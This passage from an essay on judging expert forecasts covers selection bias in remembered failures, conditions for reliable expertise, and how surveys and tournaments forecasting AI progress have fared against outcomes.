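Studies of advice suggest that people react strongly to errors. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies, and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. People formed opinions of advisers quickly and revised them unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. People also gave advice less weight than their own opinions, which Yaniv and Kleinberger attribute to people knowing their own reasons but not the adviser's.

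Giving a serious mistake some extra weight is reasonable, because good advisers rarely make one. The problem arises when people see only the mistake. *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller) reports an experiment on how people treat an adviser when they can see more of the record. Participants in Britain played the manager of a flood protection organisation and forecast a river's water level in ten rounds. In each round they made a forecast, saw an adviser's forecast and could then change their own. Some believed the adviser was a human expert and others believed it was an algorithm, but the advice was the same. The adviser's first forecast was badly wrong, and anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting money, but the other nine forecasts were good.

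The experimenters measured how far each person moved towards the advice, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely. Over the ten rounds, the 45 people with a human adviser averaged 0.31 and the 42 with an algorithm averaged 0.40. In earlier studies that Leffrang and colleagues cite, people typically averaged 0.30 to 0.35, so one bad error at the start did not destroy these advisers' influence. The experiment had no group whose adviser was right from the beginning, so we can't tell how much the error reduced their influence.

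Unlike someone who hears a famous anecdote, these participants saw the adviser's average error over the last 34 periods and watched nine good forecasts follow the bad one. The order of good and bad advice may also matter. *First Impressions Matter*, an experiment on financial advice, found that people more often followed advisers who gave good advice before bad. Someone who knows a scientist only through a notorious blunder has heard no good advice before it.

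### The correction

A little algebra shows how far selective memory can mislead. Suppose that experts make N forecasts and a share e of them are wrong. People remember each wrong forecast with probability w and each right one with probability r. They will then remember about N × e × w wrong forecasts and N × (1 − e) × r right ones. Dividing the first number by the second gives the remembered odds of error:

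remembered odds = e / (1 − e) × w / r

Here e / (1 − e) is the true odds of error and w / r is the selection factor. Therefore:

**true odds of error = remembered odds ÷ selection factor**

Tversky and Kahneman's list of names illustrates the division. People recalled very famous and less famous names in a ratio of 12.3 to 8.4, or 1.46 to 1. Dividing by the selection factor of 1.54 gives 0.95 to 1, which matches the list's true ratio of 19 to 20. This match is guaranteed because the selection factor was calculated from the same data.

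Suppose 5% of 1,000 imaginary forecasts are wrong, and people remember 20% of the errors and 0.1% of the successes. On average, they remember 10 of the 50 errors and 0.95 of the 950 successes. About 91% of the forecasts they remember are wrong, so anyone who treated those as a fair sample would greatly overestimate the true error rate of 5%. The selection factor is 20% divided by 0.1%, or 200. Dividing the remembered odds of error, about 10.5 to 1, by 200 gives odds of about 0.053 to 1, which correspond to the true error rate.

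The same remembered list is compatible with almost any error rate, depending on the selection factor.

| Selection factor | True error rate if 91% of remembered forecasts are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91% |
| 1.5 | 88% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 17% |
| 200 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1% |

Nobody knows which row applies to eminent scientists' forecasts about technology. The figure of 1.5 comes from people who had just heard every name on a short list, and is probably much too low here. For a failed forecast to reach a reader today, someone had to write it down, someone had to notice how it turned out, and writers had to keep repeating it. If each step favours errors, the factors multiply, so three steps that each favour errors by six to one give a selection factor of 216.

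The correction also doesn't work for a list that contains only failures. The remembered odds are then infinite, and dividing them by any finite number leaves them infinite. A writer who set out to list failures would have left out every success, however many there were, so we can't infer from the list how common successes are.

Comparing the reputations of sceptics and enthusiasts is risky because their selection factors may differ. Suppose people remember ten errors for every success by sceptics and four for every success by enthusiasts, and the selection factors are 100 for sceptics and 10 for enthusiasts. The sceptics have the worse reputation, but their true error rate is 9%, compared with 29% for the enthusiasts. If the factors were swapped, the enthusiasts would have a much better record than the sceptics. Since both factors are unknown, it is safer to count the errors in a set of forecasts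 chosen without regard to whether they were right.

*Failures in technology forecasting?* quotes the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, who complains that people who think long-range forecasting is feasible list a few forecasts that now look prescient, while those who think it is hopeless list a few that failed badly.

### Four found by searching and four drawn at random

In the sampling argument, MichaelA compared error rates of 1% and 99%. Few people believe that experts are nearly always wrong, so the comparison is worth repeating with 50% in place of 99%. Suppose there are 1,000 forecasts, each right or wrong independently of the others, and a writer searches through them, recognises every error and stops after finding four.

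| Share of forecasts that are wrong | Chance that the search finds four errors | Chance that four forecasts drawn at random are all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 1 in a trillion |
| 1% | 99.0% | 1 in 100 million |
| 50% | almost 100% | 1 in 16 |

If the error rate is 1%, the 1,000 forecasts contain about ten errors, and there is about a 99% chance that the writer can find four. If the rate is 50%, there are about 500 errors, and the writer is practically certain to find four. The likelihood ratio in favour of the higher rate is therefore 100 to 99, or about 1.01. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should raise their probability for the higher rate from 50% to about 50.3%.

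For four forecasts drawn at random, the likelihood ratio is 1/16 divided by one in 100 million, which is 6.25 million. The same reader should now be almost certain that the higher rate is correct. The four forecasts could be identical in both cases, and the reader's conclusions would differ only because of how someone chose them.

The argument depends on the search being thorough or the pool being large. If the writer notices only one error in five, an error rate of 1% would give the writer about two errors to cite from 1,000 forecasts, and the chance of finding at least four falls to 14%. The likelihood ratio then rises to 7, which is some evidence. With 10,000 forecasts, the ratio falls back to almost exactly 1. Scientists have surely made more than 10,000 forecasts about technology, though perhaps not that many confident public denials by the leading expert on the question.

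Real forecasts aren't independent either. Three of the four cases MichaelA examines concern nuclear energy, so even if they had been chosen at random, they would amount to fewer than four independent tests.

In the same post, MichaelA suggests that the list might count slightly in the experts' favour. If Ord, Yudkowsky and Russell all had to rely on the same few murky stories, perhaps clear-cut failures are hard to find. He calls this weak evidence and says he did not actively search himself. The clearer failures by Bohr and Haldane count against the suggestion.

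### When a few cases are enough

Famous failures can still refute the view that experts are almost never wrong. If experts had an error rate of 0.1%, 1,000 forecasts would usually contain only about one error, and even a perfect search would have only a 1.9% chance of finding four. Finding four therefore favours an error rate of 1% over one of 0.1% by about fifty to one. In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, MichaelA similarly concedes that the cases shouldn't change our minds much unless we started out thinking that experts are almost certainly right. He adds that many people may implicitly think this, and that Ord and Yudkowsky do well to challenge it. A handful of failures can move such people from near-certainty to ordinary caution, but it isn't enough to establish whether experts are wrong 1% or 50% of the time.

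A commenter on the post defended small samples with an example from Douglas Hubbard's book *How to Measure Anything*. If you have no idea what a gram is, you can learn a great deal about the weight of the sweets in a packet by weighing one taken at random. MichaelA agreed, and edited the post to put more emphasis on whether the sample is representative than on its size. The example depends on the random choice, because a sweet chosen for being the heaviest in the packet would be a poor guide to the others.

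Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, made a stronger reply. He argued that even hand-picked cases are informative if they come from a small enough set. Suppose history contains only a hundred important technological advances, including nuclear weapons and aeroplanes. If those two caught almost the whole world by surprise, then at least 2% of important advances did. The true share may be higher, since nobody has checked the other 98.

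*Littlewood's Law and the Global Media*, an essay on why striking news stories mislead, similarly argues that how much anecdotes tell you depends on the size of the population they are drawn from. Ten anecdotes about bad behaviour are some evidence about a village of a hundred people, but practically none about a world of ten billion.

Kokotajlo's argument succeeds because he counts technologies instead of forecasts. MichaelA accepted it and agreed that the most important technologies are the ones that matter here, though he thought Ord and Yudkowsky sometimes write as if their claims covered technology forecasts in general.

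The 2% figure assumes that both advances surprised almost everyone, but newspapers were discussing uranium bombs throughout 1939. It is also a share of the technologies that arrived, so it gives a rough chance that human-level AI will surprise almost everyone if it comes, but doesn't measure the share of expert denials that are wrong. Even so, a 2% chance is enough to support Ord's point about stakes.

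Kokotajlo also proposed getting a better sample by checking how many technologies on a list from AI Impacts, where he then worked, had surprised experts at the time. The list covers technologies that advanced far faster than earlier trends. It isn't random, because advances that break trends are probably more surprising than most, but AI Impacts didn't select technologies because experts had been wrong about them. MichaelA liked the idea but thought some versions would be hard to carry out.

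### Recorded predictions about AI

Lists of famous denials contain too many experts who expected a technology too late, while collections of AI predictions contain too many early dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons for the bias toward early dates. People who expect human-level AI within ten years are more worried or excited about it than people who expect it in a hundred, so they talk about it more, and publishers are probably more eager to print what they write. People are also more likely to enter a field if they are optimistic about its progress, which makes experts more optimistic than they would be if they had joined at random. People also like to say surprising things, but this favors very late dates as well as very early ones.

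Some of the bias comes from how researchers record predictions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that before 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to converse as a human would. One collection of AI predictions included Kurzweil's prediction but left out Kapor's. It also included several estimates of 70 years from people who had apparently had to choose between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never", but left out the people who chose the other two answers. AI Impacts later tried to correct these errors.

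Other omissions are harder to correct. AI Impacts imagines ten people who each write a book about 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so their predictions will be recorded, while those who expect it later will have no reason to bring it up.

Someone who compiles forecasts can introduce the same bias by choosing whom to include. *Timelines to transformative AI* collects individual forecasts, and its compiler explained in the comments that the first list of well-known people had leaned heavily one way, probably towards short timelines. The compiler then sought out the economist Robin Hanson's views to balance it.

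AI Impacts estimated the size of these effects by comparing groups of predictions. Public statements gave median dates less than a decade earlier than surveys did, and the optimism of people who choose to work on AI accounted for a difference of around two decades. Both are rough guesses, made when predictions ranged over about a century, so adding twenty years to a forecast of 2027 would make no sense. The comparison does support giving surveys more weight than dates that people volunteer, because surveys also reach people who would never have written about the subject.

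Timing also biases which predictions we remember as failures. Until human-level AI arrives, we can only show that a prediction was wrong if it was too early, as 1985 was. Someone who predicted 2150 may be badly wrong, but we can't show it yet. Once a technology arrives, everyone who predicted a later date turns out to be wrong at the same time. This is partly why the stories about flight and atomic power feature sceptics, while those about Simon and Minsky feature enthusiasts.

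## Choosing which experts and which questions to compare

Even a fair sample of expert forecasts is useful only if those forecasts resemble the one in dispute. AI researchers today work in a different science from Rutherford and usually face a different question. His error is evidence about their judgement only if whatever caused it also affects them, so we need to know what makes expert judgement reliable.

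### What makes expert judgement reliable

The best-known answer comes from *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Klein had spent much of his studying people with very good intuitions, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions for skill. The environment must be regular, so that signs the expert can observe have a stable connection to what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice in it with quick, clear feedback.

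Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although they couldn't at first explain how. Stock-pickers fail the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. An environment can be regular and still uncertain. In poker, for example, good players lose plenty of hands but win over time. Practice can't make up for a lack of regularity, because experience gives accurate feedback only if the task itself is predictable, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*.

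Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, and so spread the disease he had predicted.

Most professionals are skilled at only part of their job. Auditors who are good at checking what customers owe a company may be much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. They cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found expertise among physicists, astronomers and livestock judges, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared in both groups.

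Rutherford fits this pattern well. He had decades of clear experimental results about what happens when a particle hits an atom, and he was right about that. But he had learned almost nothing from them about how long it takes to get from a discovery to a power station. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and Rutherford's wider dismissal probably rested on it, because his calculations covered only protons.

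Experts often don't notice when they are outside their area of skill. Plous's *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp in which 32 psychologists and students read a patient's case history in four parts and answered the same questions after each part. After the first part, they were right 26% of the time and their average confidence was 33%. Their confidence rose as they read more, but their accuracy barely changed, and the qualified psychologists' results did not differ significantly from the students'. Inside knowledge may therefore make experts more confident in a forecast without making the forecast better.

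### Weather forecasters and doctors

American weather forecasters have attached probabilities to their forecasts for decades. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), Murphy and Winkler reviewed programmes where forecasters did this for rain and for daily high and low temperatures, and concluded that they can give reliable probabilities. Doctors did much worse in Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead's *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (1981), a study of physicians at a clinic treating patients who might have pneumonia. According to a book quoted in the Behavioral Scientist's *Who’s more accurate*, it rained almost 90% of the time when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, but only about 15% of patients had pneumonia when doctors gave a 90% chance of it.

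The usual explanation is that weather forecasters get better feedback than doctors. A forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, while a doctor may never hear what happened to a patient. Incentives may matter too, because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray.

The doctors' judgements were still informative. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found that the doctors responded sensibly to how much each symptom mattered and appeared to use base rates correctly. They could tell which patients were more likely to be ill, but their probability estimates were far too high. Someone who knew their record could have read "90%" as 15% and learned more than by ignoring the doctors.

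A more recent survey found the same pattern. According to the limbic, a medical news site, Daniel Morgan of the University of Maryland and colleagues gave four clinical scenarios to 553 doctors, nurses and physician assistants in eight American states. AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* reports that senior doctors put the chance of pneumonia at 95% after a positive X-ray and 50% after a negative one. The correct figures were 46–65% and 10–19%. The doctors correctly judged pneumonia more likely after a positive X-ray than after a negative one, but both estimates were too high.

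It takes a long record to tell whether an expert is more like the forecasters or the doctors. Plous writes that the only reliable way to assess someone's calibration is to compare their confidence with their accuracy across hundreds of judgements.

### Political experts and behavioural scientists

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known long study of political forecasting. From the 1980s to 2003, he collected about 82,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. A typical question asked how likely something was to stay about the same, increase, or decrease. Kahneman and Klein report that these experts predicted long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

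They conclude that nobody can do this task, because large historical developments are too complex to forecast. That goes a little further than the evidence, since one group's failure doesn't prove that every method would fail. The time horizon also matters. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) cites superforecasters, bridge players and weather forecasters as proof that good calibration is possible, but superforecasters earned that reputation mostly on questions that resolved within about a year.

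In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) tested academics on a question about their own field. In a large online experiment, people pressed the A and B keys as fast as they could under incentives that included different rates of pay and psychological encouragements. The researchers then asked 208 economists, behavioural economists and psychologists to predict how well 15 of these incentives would work, and asked several hundred students and other non-experts the same question.

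The academics did well as a group, and their average forecast was more accurate than 96% of their individual forecasts. They also predicted the size of the effects more accurately than the non-experts did, but were no better at ranking the incentives from best to worst. Academics with more citations or a higher rank were no more accurate than the others, but those who did well on some questions tended to do well on the rest.

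These results weaken the argument from famous experts' mistakes, which relies on individual forecasts by people of the highest standing. If standing doesn't predict accuracy, we can learn little from Rutherford's error about what physicists as a group could have forecast. We also have less reason to defer to a single expert because of their fame. But predicting how people will perform on a key-pressing task is very different from predicting the invention of reactors, and averaging forecasts cancels out only the errors that experts don't share. No physicist foresaw fission, so polling more of them wouldn't have helped much.

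Simple rules are another benchmark for individual experts. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human predictions with mechanical ones. The mechanical predictions were better in 63 studies, about as good in 65 and worse in 8. Rules do well where the available signs predict the outcome only weakly, because they use those signs consistently.

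### Three different skills in AI

"AI expert" can mean someone who is good at building AI systems, at forecasting what they will be able to do, or at judging how they will affect society. These skills meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions to different degrees.

| Skill | Regular environment? | Quick, clear feedback? | Closest profession above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building AI systems | Largely, although new methods keep changing it | Yes, often within hours or weeks | Physicists in the laboratory |
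| Forecasting a specific feat a year or two ahead | Partly, where progress follows a trend | Yes, for those who record and score their forecasts | Superforecasters |
| Forecasting human-level AI decades ahead | Unknown | No | Tetlock's political experts |
| Judging effects on jobs, politics or daily life | Weakly, because people and institutions react | Slow and open to dispute | Tetlock's political experts |

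An engineer who trains a model and measures it the same week can quickly learn which changes help, and so has good reason to be confident about the next training run. Few researchers get comparable practice at forecasting, but they could. According to the Behavioural Insights Team, people can train their calibration by habit, much as they build physical fitness.

Hinton's remark about radiologists required two of these skills, because it depended on both what neural networks can learn and how hospitals adopt new tools. Someone who studies hospitals would have known more about adoption, but Tetlock's results suggest that knowing a subject well doesn't guarantee good long-range forecasts about it.

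Rutherford's error is therefore most relevant when a leading AI researcher says that some distant capability is impossible or very far off. In both cases, a skilled builder is making a kind of forecast that their work gives them little practice at making. The comparison is imperfect because Rutherford wasn't trying to build a source of power, while many AI researchers are trying to build more capable AI and can watch its test results improve. His error has little relevance when a researcher says that a particular method will fail next month. The same reasoning applies to enthusiasts, because writing programs gave Simon no practice at forecasting twenty years ahead. Whether skill at forecasting capabilities extends to judging danger is a separate question.

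### The expert who always says no

When an event is rare, even a complete count of an expert's errors can mislead. Scott Alexander explains why in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He imagines a security guard who assumes every noise is the wind. Robbers almost never come, so the guard is right 99.9% of the time, but his employer could replace him with a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it. Alexander also imagines a futurist who responds to every excited announcement about technology by saying it won't change anything.

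Alexander also imagines an island whose volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year. Some of the queen's advisers study the lava and occasionally raise the alarm, while others secretly follow a rule of always saying the volcano won't erupt. The queen punishes false alarms and promotes the confident advisers, so when the volcano erupts, only advisers who follow this rule are left. This could easily happen, because someone who follows it has a 96% chance of getting through a forty-year career without a mistake.

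We can use likelihood ratios to see what the queen has lost. Suppose an adviser who studies the lava predicts no eruption in 95% of the years without one and in 20% of the years with one.

| | Always says no | Studies the lava |
|---|---|---|
| Says no when no eruption is coming | 100% | 95% |
| Says no when an eruption is coming | 100% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio of a "no", against an eruption | 1 | 4.75 |
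| Chance of an eruption after a "no" | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Chance of an eruption after an alarm | No alarms | 1.6% |
| Share of years in which the adviser is wrong | 0.1% | 5% |

The adviser who studies the lava is wrong fifty times as often as the other adviser, almost always by raising a false alarm. Yet only the lava adviser's answers should change the queen's mind. A "no" from the other adviser leaves the chance of an eruption at 0.1%, the same as if nobody had spoken.

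Alexander's main worry is that people will mistake this kind of repetition for evidence. Someone starts out 99.9% sure that nothing will happen, hears several experts agree, and becomes 99.999% sure. If those experts always say no, their agreement doesn't justify any increase in confidence. Three independent advisers who had each studied the lava would justify an increase of about this size, because their combined likelihood ratio is 4.75 × 4.75 × 4.75, or about 107.

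Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Rock is Strong*, accepts part of this but doubts that such simple rules are right 99.9% of the time outside thought experiments. Alexander describes a sceptical columnist who condemns every strange-sounding idea and was wrong about fluvoxamine as a Covid treatment. Mowshowitz calculates that, with even one error, she would need to write a thousand columns to be right 99.9% of the time, which would take about ten years at two a week. Denying that an untested drug works is much less safe than denying that a perpetual motion machine works, which is always safe.

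Zvi also argues that keeping score would expose the futurist, whose Brier score would "explode" the first time something surprising happened. That is true of the log score, which becomes infinite when an event happens that the forecaster gave no chance, but the Brier score would hardly move. Over many centuries on the island, an adviser who gave a 0% chance every year would average a Brier score of 0.00100, and one who turned the signs in the lava into correct probabilities would average 0.00099. Until the first eruption, the adviser who gave 0% would have a perfect score on both measures. The futurist is easier to expose, because forecasts about technology cover many questions and surprises happen more often than eruptions.

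His other explanation is incentives: the queen said she wanted warnings but punished the people who gave them. Zvi suggests that she work out how often she should hear a warning and become suspicious if too many years pass without one. Readers can apply the same test to an AI sceptic by asking what the sceptic would accept as a sign that a large change was coming, and whether the sceptic has ever said that one was.

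Zvi also defends ignoring some alarms. If a hurricane warning means only a 2% chance of a hurricane, he thinks ships should usually sail anyway. The chance of an eruption after an alarm on the island is similar, at 1.6%, but an eruption would kill everyone there, which could make even a costly evacuation worthwhile. He makes the same exception for dangers such as an unsafe artificial general intelligence, where the calculation "looks very different".

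An expert who always says yes is just as uninformative. Someone who says every year that human-level AI is ten years away will be right if it arrives ten years after one of those predictions, but they would have said the same thing in any other year. Someone who calls every new model a catastrophe tells us no more than the futurist who dismisses them all.

A low error count or a single spectacular miss therefore isn't enough to show whether an adviser has skill. The adviser who studies the lava fails to predict one eruption in five, but a queen who dismissed that adviser after such a miss would lose her only source of information.

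A wrong forecast should count more against experts the more confident they were. Plous notes that before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart, on the 25th shuttle mission, NASA's official estimate was one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. At that rate, the chance of a failure within 25 missions was about 1 in 4,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating the accident, found that working engineers put the risk closer to 1 in 100, which makes a failure within 25 missions about 22% likely. The accident was nearly 900 times more probable under the engineers' estimate. That one failure was enough to discredit the official estimate, but not the engineers at the same agency. Plous also asks whether NASA's managers believed their figure or only needed to appear confident, so the accident may not even show that they judged the risk badly.

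### Rules for choosing a reference class

Zvi observes that the share of strange-sounding ideas that turn out to be true depends on which ideas we count as strange-sounding. Similarly, the rate of expert error depends on which experts and questions we include. A few rules make it harder to choose only the cases that give the answer we want.

1. Define the class by what people knew before the outcome. "Public denials by leading researchers" is a usable class. "Experts who laughed at something that later worked" is not, because everyone in it was wrong.
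2. Match the task, not the job title. A physicist forecasting an invention may be a better comparison for an AI researcher forecasting one than another AI researcher explaining how a model works.
3. Match the time horizon and the feedback. Forecasts for next year and for the next fifty years belong in different classes.
4. Match the direction of the claim and the penalty for each kind of error. Doctors who see too much pneumonia are a poor comparison for scientists who deny that something will happen.
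5. Put both sides in the same class. If it covers leading scientists forecasting their own field decades ahead, it includes Simon as well as Rutherford.
6. Try a second reasonable class, and if the answer changes, give both answers.

These rules can conflict. A class that matches closely on every point may contain only two or three forecasts, while a broader class will contain more forecasts, but they will be less alike.

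Even careful choices can lead to different discounts. Suppose an AI researcher is 90% sure that no AI system will perform a certain task within two years. We could reasonably compare the researcher to weather forecasters, because the researcher sees new test results every week and the question will be settled soon. When weather forecasters are 90% sure, they are right about 90% of the time, so we should give AI about a 10% chance of performing the task.

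Another comparison is with people who have never had their forecasts scored, as is probably true of the researcher. Plous describes a 1977 experiment in which Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people which of two causes of death was more common and what odds they would give on being right. Accuracy matched confidence fairly well up to odds of about 3 to 1, or 75% confidence. Beyond that, accuracy hardly improved, and people who gave odds of 100 to 1 were right only 73% of the time. By this comparison, a researcher who is 90% sure that AI won't perform the task has about a three-quarters chance of being right, which leaves about a 25% chance that AI will perform it.

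The weather comparison supports no discount, while the causes-of-death comparison cuts the odds against the AI from 9 to 1 (a 10% chance) to about 3 to 1 (25%). The people in that experiment weren't experts on causes of death, so it probably exaggerates the discount for a researcher forecasting their own field. The difference doesn't affect whether to take a precaution that is worthwhile at a 5% chance, but it does if the precaution is worthwhile only at 20%. In that case, the best way to choose between the comparisons is to check how the researcher's earlier forecasts turned out.

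## How accurate forecasts about AI have been

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the 1950s. The experts' dates were similar to everyone else's, and over a third of the predictors expected human-level AI to be 15 to 25 years away. But most of the predictors had volunteered their dates, so the collection probably includes too many early ones. A fairer test is to ask a whole group the same questions in advance and then check every answer.

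### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Scott Alexander graded the forecasts for Asterisk in 2023 and found that as many median dates were too early as too late. He also checked the ranges of dates that the researchers were 90% sure of and found only one miss, the video game Angry Birds, in which AI had still not beaten the best human players.

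An even balance of errors can hide two opposite biases. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the researchers underestimated AI in language and programming and overestimated it in games and robotics. Their median date for AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066, but AI had done it by 2026, some 40 years earlier.

The researchers' dates for human-level AI are harder to use. Grace asked about it in two ways that she considered equivalent. The median answer was 2061 for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2138 for when machines could do this for every occupation. Since the change in wording moved the median by 77 years, the researchers probably had no settled view, and there is little point in adjusting their date for bias.

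Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and this time the forecasts were much less accurate. By 2023, AI had reached nine of the 32 milestones. The researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of being reached so early. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, at most about three of the 32 would have been reached so early. All nine also came before their median dates, but that alone proves little, because the earliest median date was 2024 and no milestone could be late yet.

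Three of the nine had already happened when the researchers answered, which suggests that many of the researchers were guessing. Another five came from a single product, ChatGPT, which appeared three months after the survey closed. The researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as six for something hard but not impossible, and give the same number whenever anyone asks. The surveys partly support this. Between 2016 and 2022, the researchers' predicted dates moved later by a median of three years. They would have moved by six if the researchers had given the same number of years both times.

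### Forecasting contests

People who compete at forecasting made similar mistakes. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted AI systems' scores on two benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in many academic and professional subjects, and MATH has problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Planned Obsolescence reports that the superforecasters expected the best scores by June 2022 to be 57% on MMLU and 13% on MATH, and thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. The best scores were actually 68% on MMLU and 50% on MATH.

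Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH had been even lower than theirs. A year later, having seen how large his error was, he made new forecasts for July 2023 that were much more accurate. The actual MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th, where the 50th would be the exact middle.

A longer contest, on the forecasting website Metaculus, covered more than benchmarks. The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned it in 2019, and it had 111 questions about AI progress. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined the site's combined forecasts for the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. He tested for bias by checking where each outcome fell within its forecast range. If forecasts are unbiased, outcomes should be spread evenly across the ranges, with as many above the middle as below it.

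Prieto found no sign of bias across all the questions together, but there were differences by subject. The forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as technology companies' market value, but this could easily have been chance.

Prieto doubts that we can learn much about AI from some of these questions. Some of the computing questions concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after ChatGPT came out.

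The forecasts were not very accurate in either direction. Prieto used a log score on which higher is better and a forecaster who treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely gets zero. The tournament's forecasts averaged 0.70, and about 30% of them scored below zero. The average for all questions of this type on Metaculus was 2.17. Either the prizes had not helped or the questions were unusually hard.

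### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and others experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. They wanted to learn whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and whether the more accurate forecasters held particular views about long-term risks.

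By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
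| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios makes the results about 65 times more probable under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters'. But that calculation treats the questions as independent, and one advance in language models can raise several scores at once. If all four questions amount to a single test, the ratio is between two and four.

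Both groups made the opposite mistake on green technology, overestimating progress, and here the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. So neither group was simply pessimistic about technology.

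Over all 38 questions, the two groups tied. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. But expertise and forecasting skill did improve accuracy. A typical educated member of the public, answering the same questions, would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the participants.

But individual participants did worse than two simple rules: predict no change, or predict that the current trend will continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would be a poor guide to AI benchmark scores, but extending the trend might be a reasonable one.

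Combining forecasts improved accuracy a lot. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. It may have been slightly more accurate than a forecast of no change, but it was not more accurate than an extrapolation of the trend.

The organisers also sorted the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' views on risk. The more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about any of the long-term dangers. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

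### Forecasts for 2025

Most people in these contests expected AI to advance at a moderate pace. Participants in a survey by AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, had much more dramatic expectations. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. The 421 participants, mostly AI Digest's own followers and subscribers, forecast how AI would develop during 2025, and the research group Epoch AI later scored their answers.

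| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
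| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

On the five benchmarks, the median forecast was almost exactly right twice, too low twice and too high once. This is much better than in 2021 or 2022. Forecasters may have learned to expect rapid progress, or this self-selected group may always have expected it. People who expected machines to surpass human workers after 2030 made slightly more accurate forecasts than those who expected it sooner, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. As Epoch AI notes, someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still doubt that the scores mean much.

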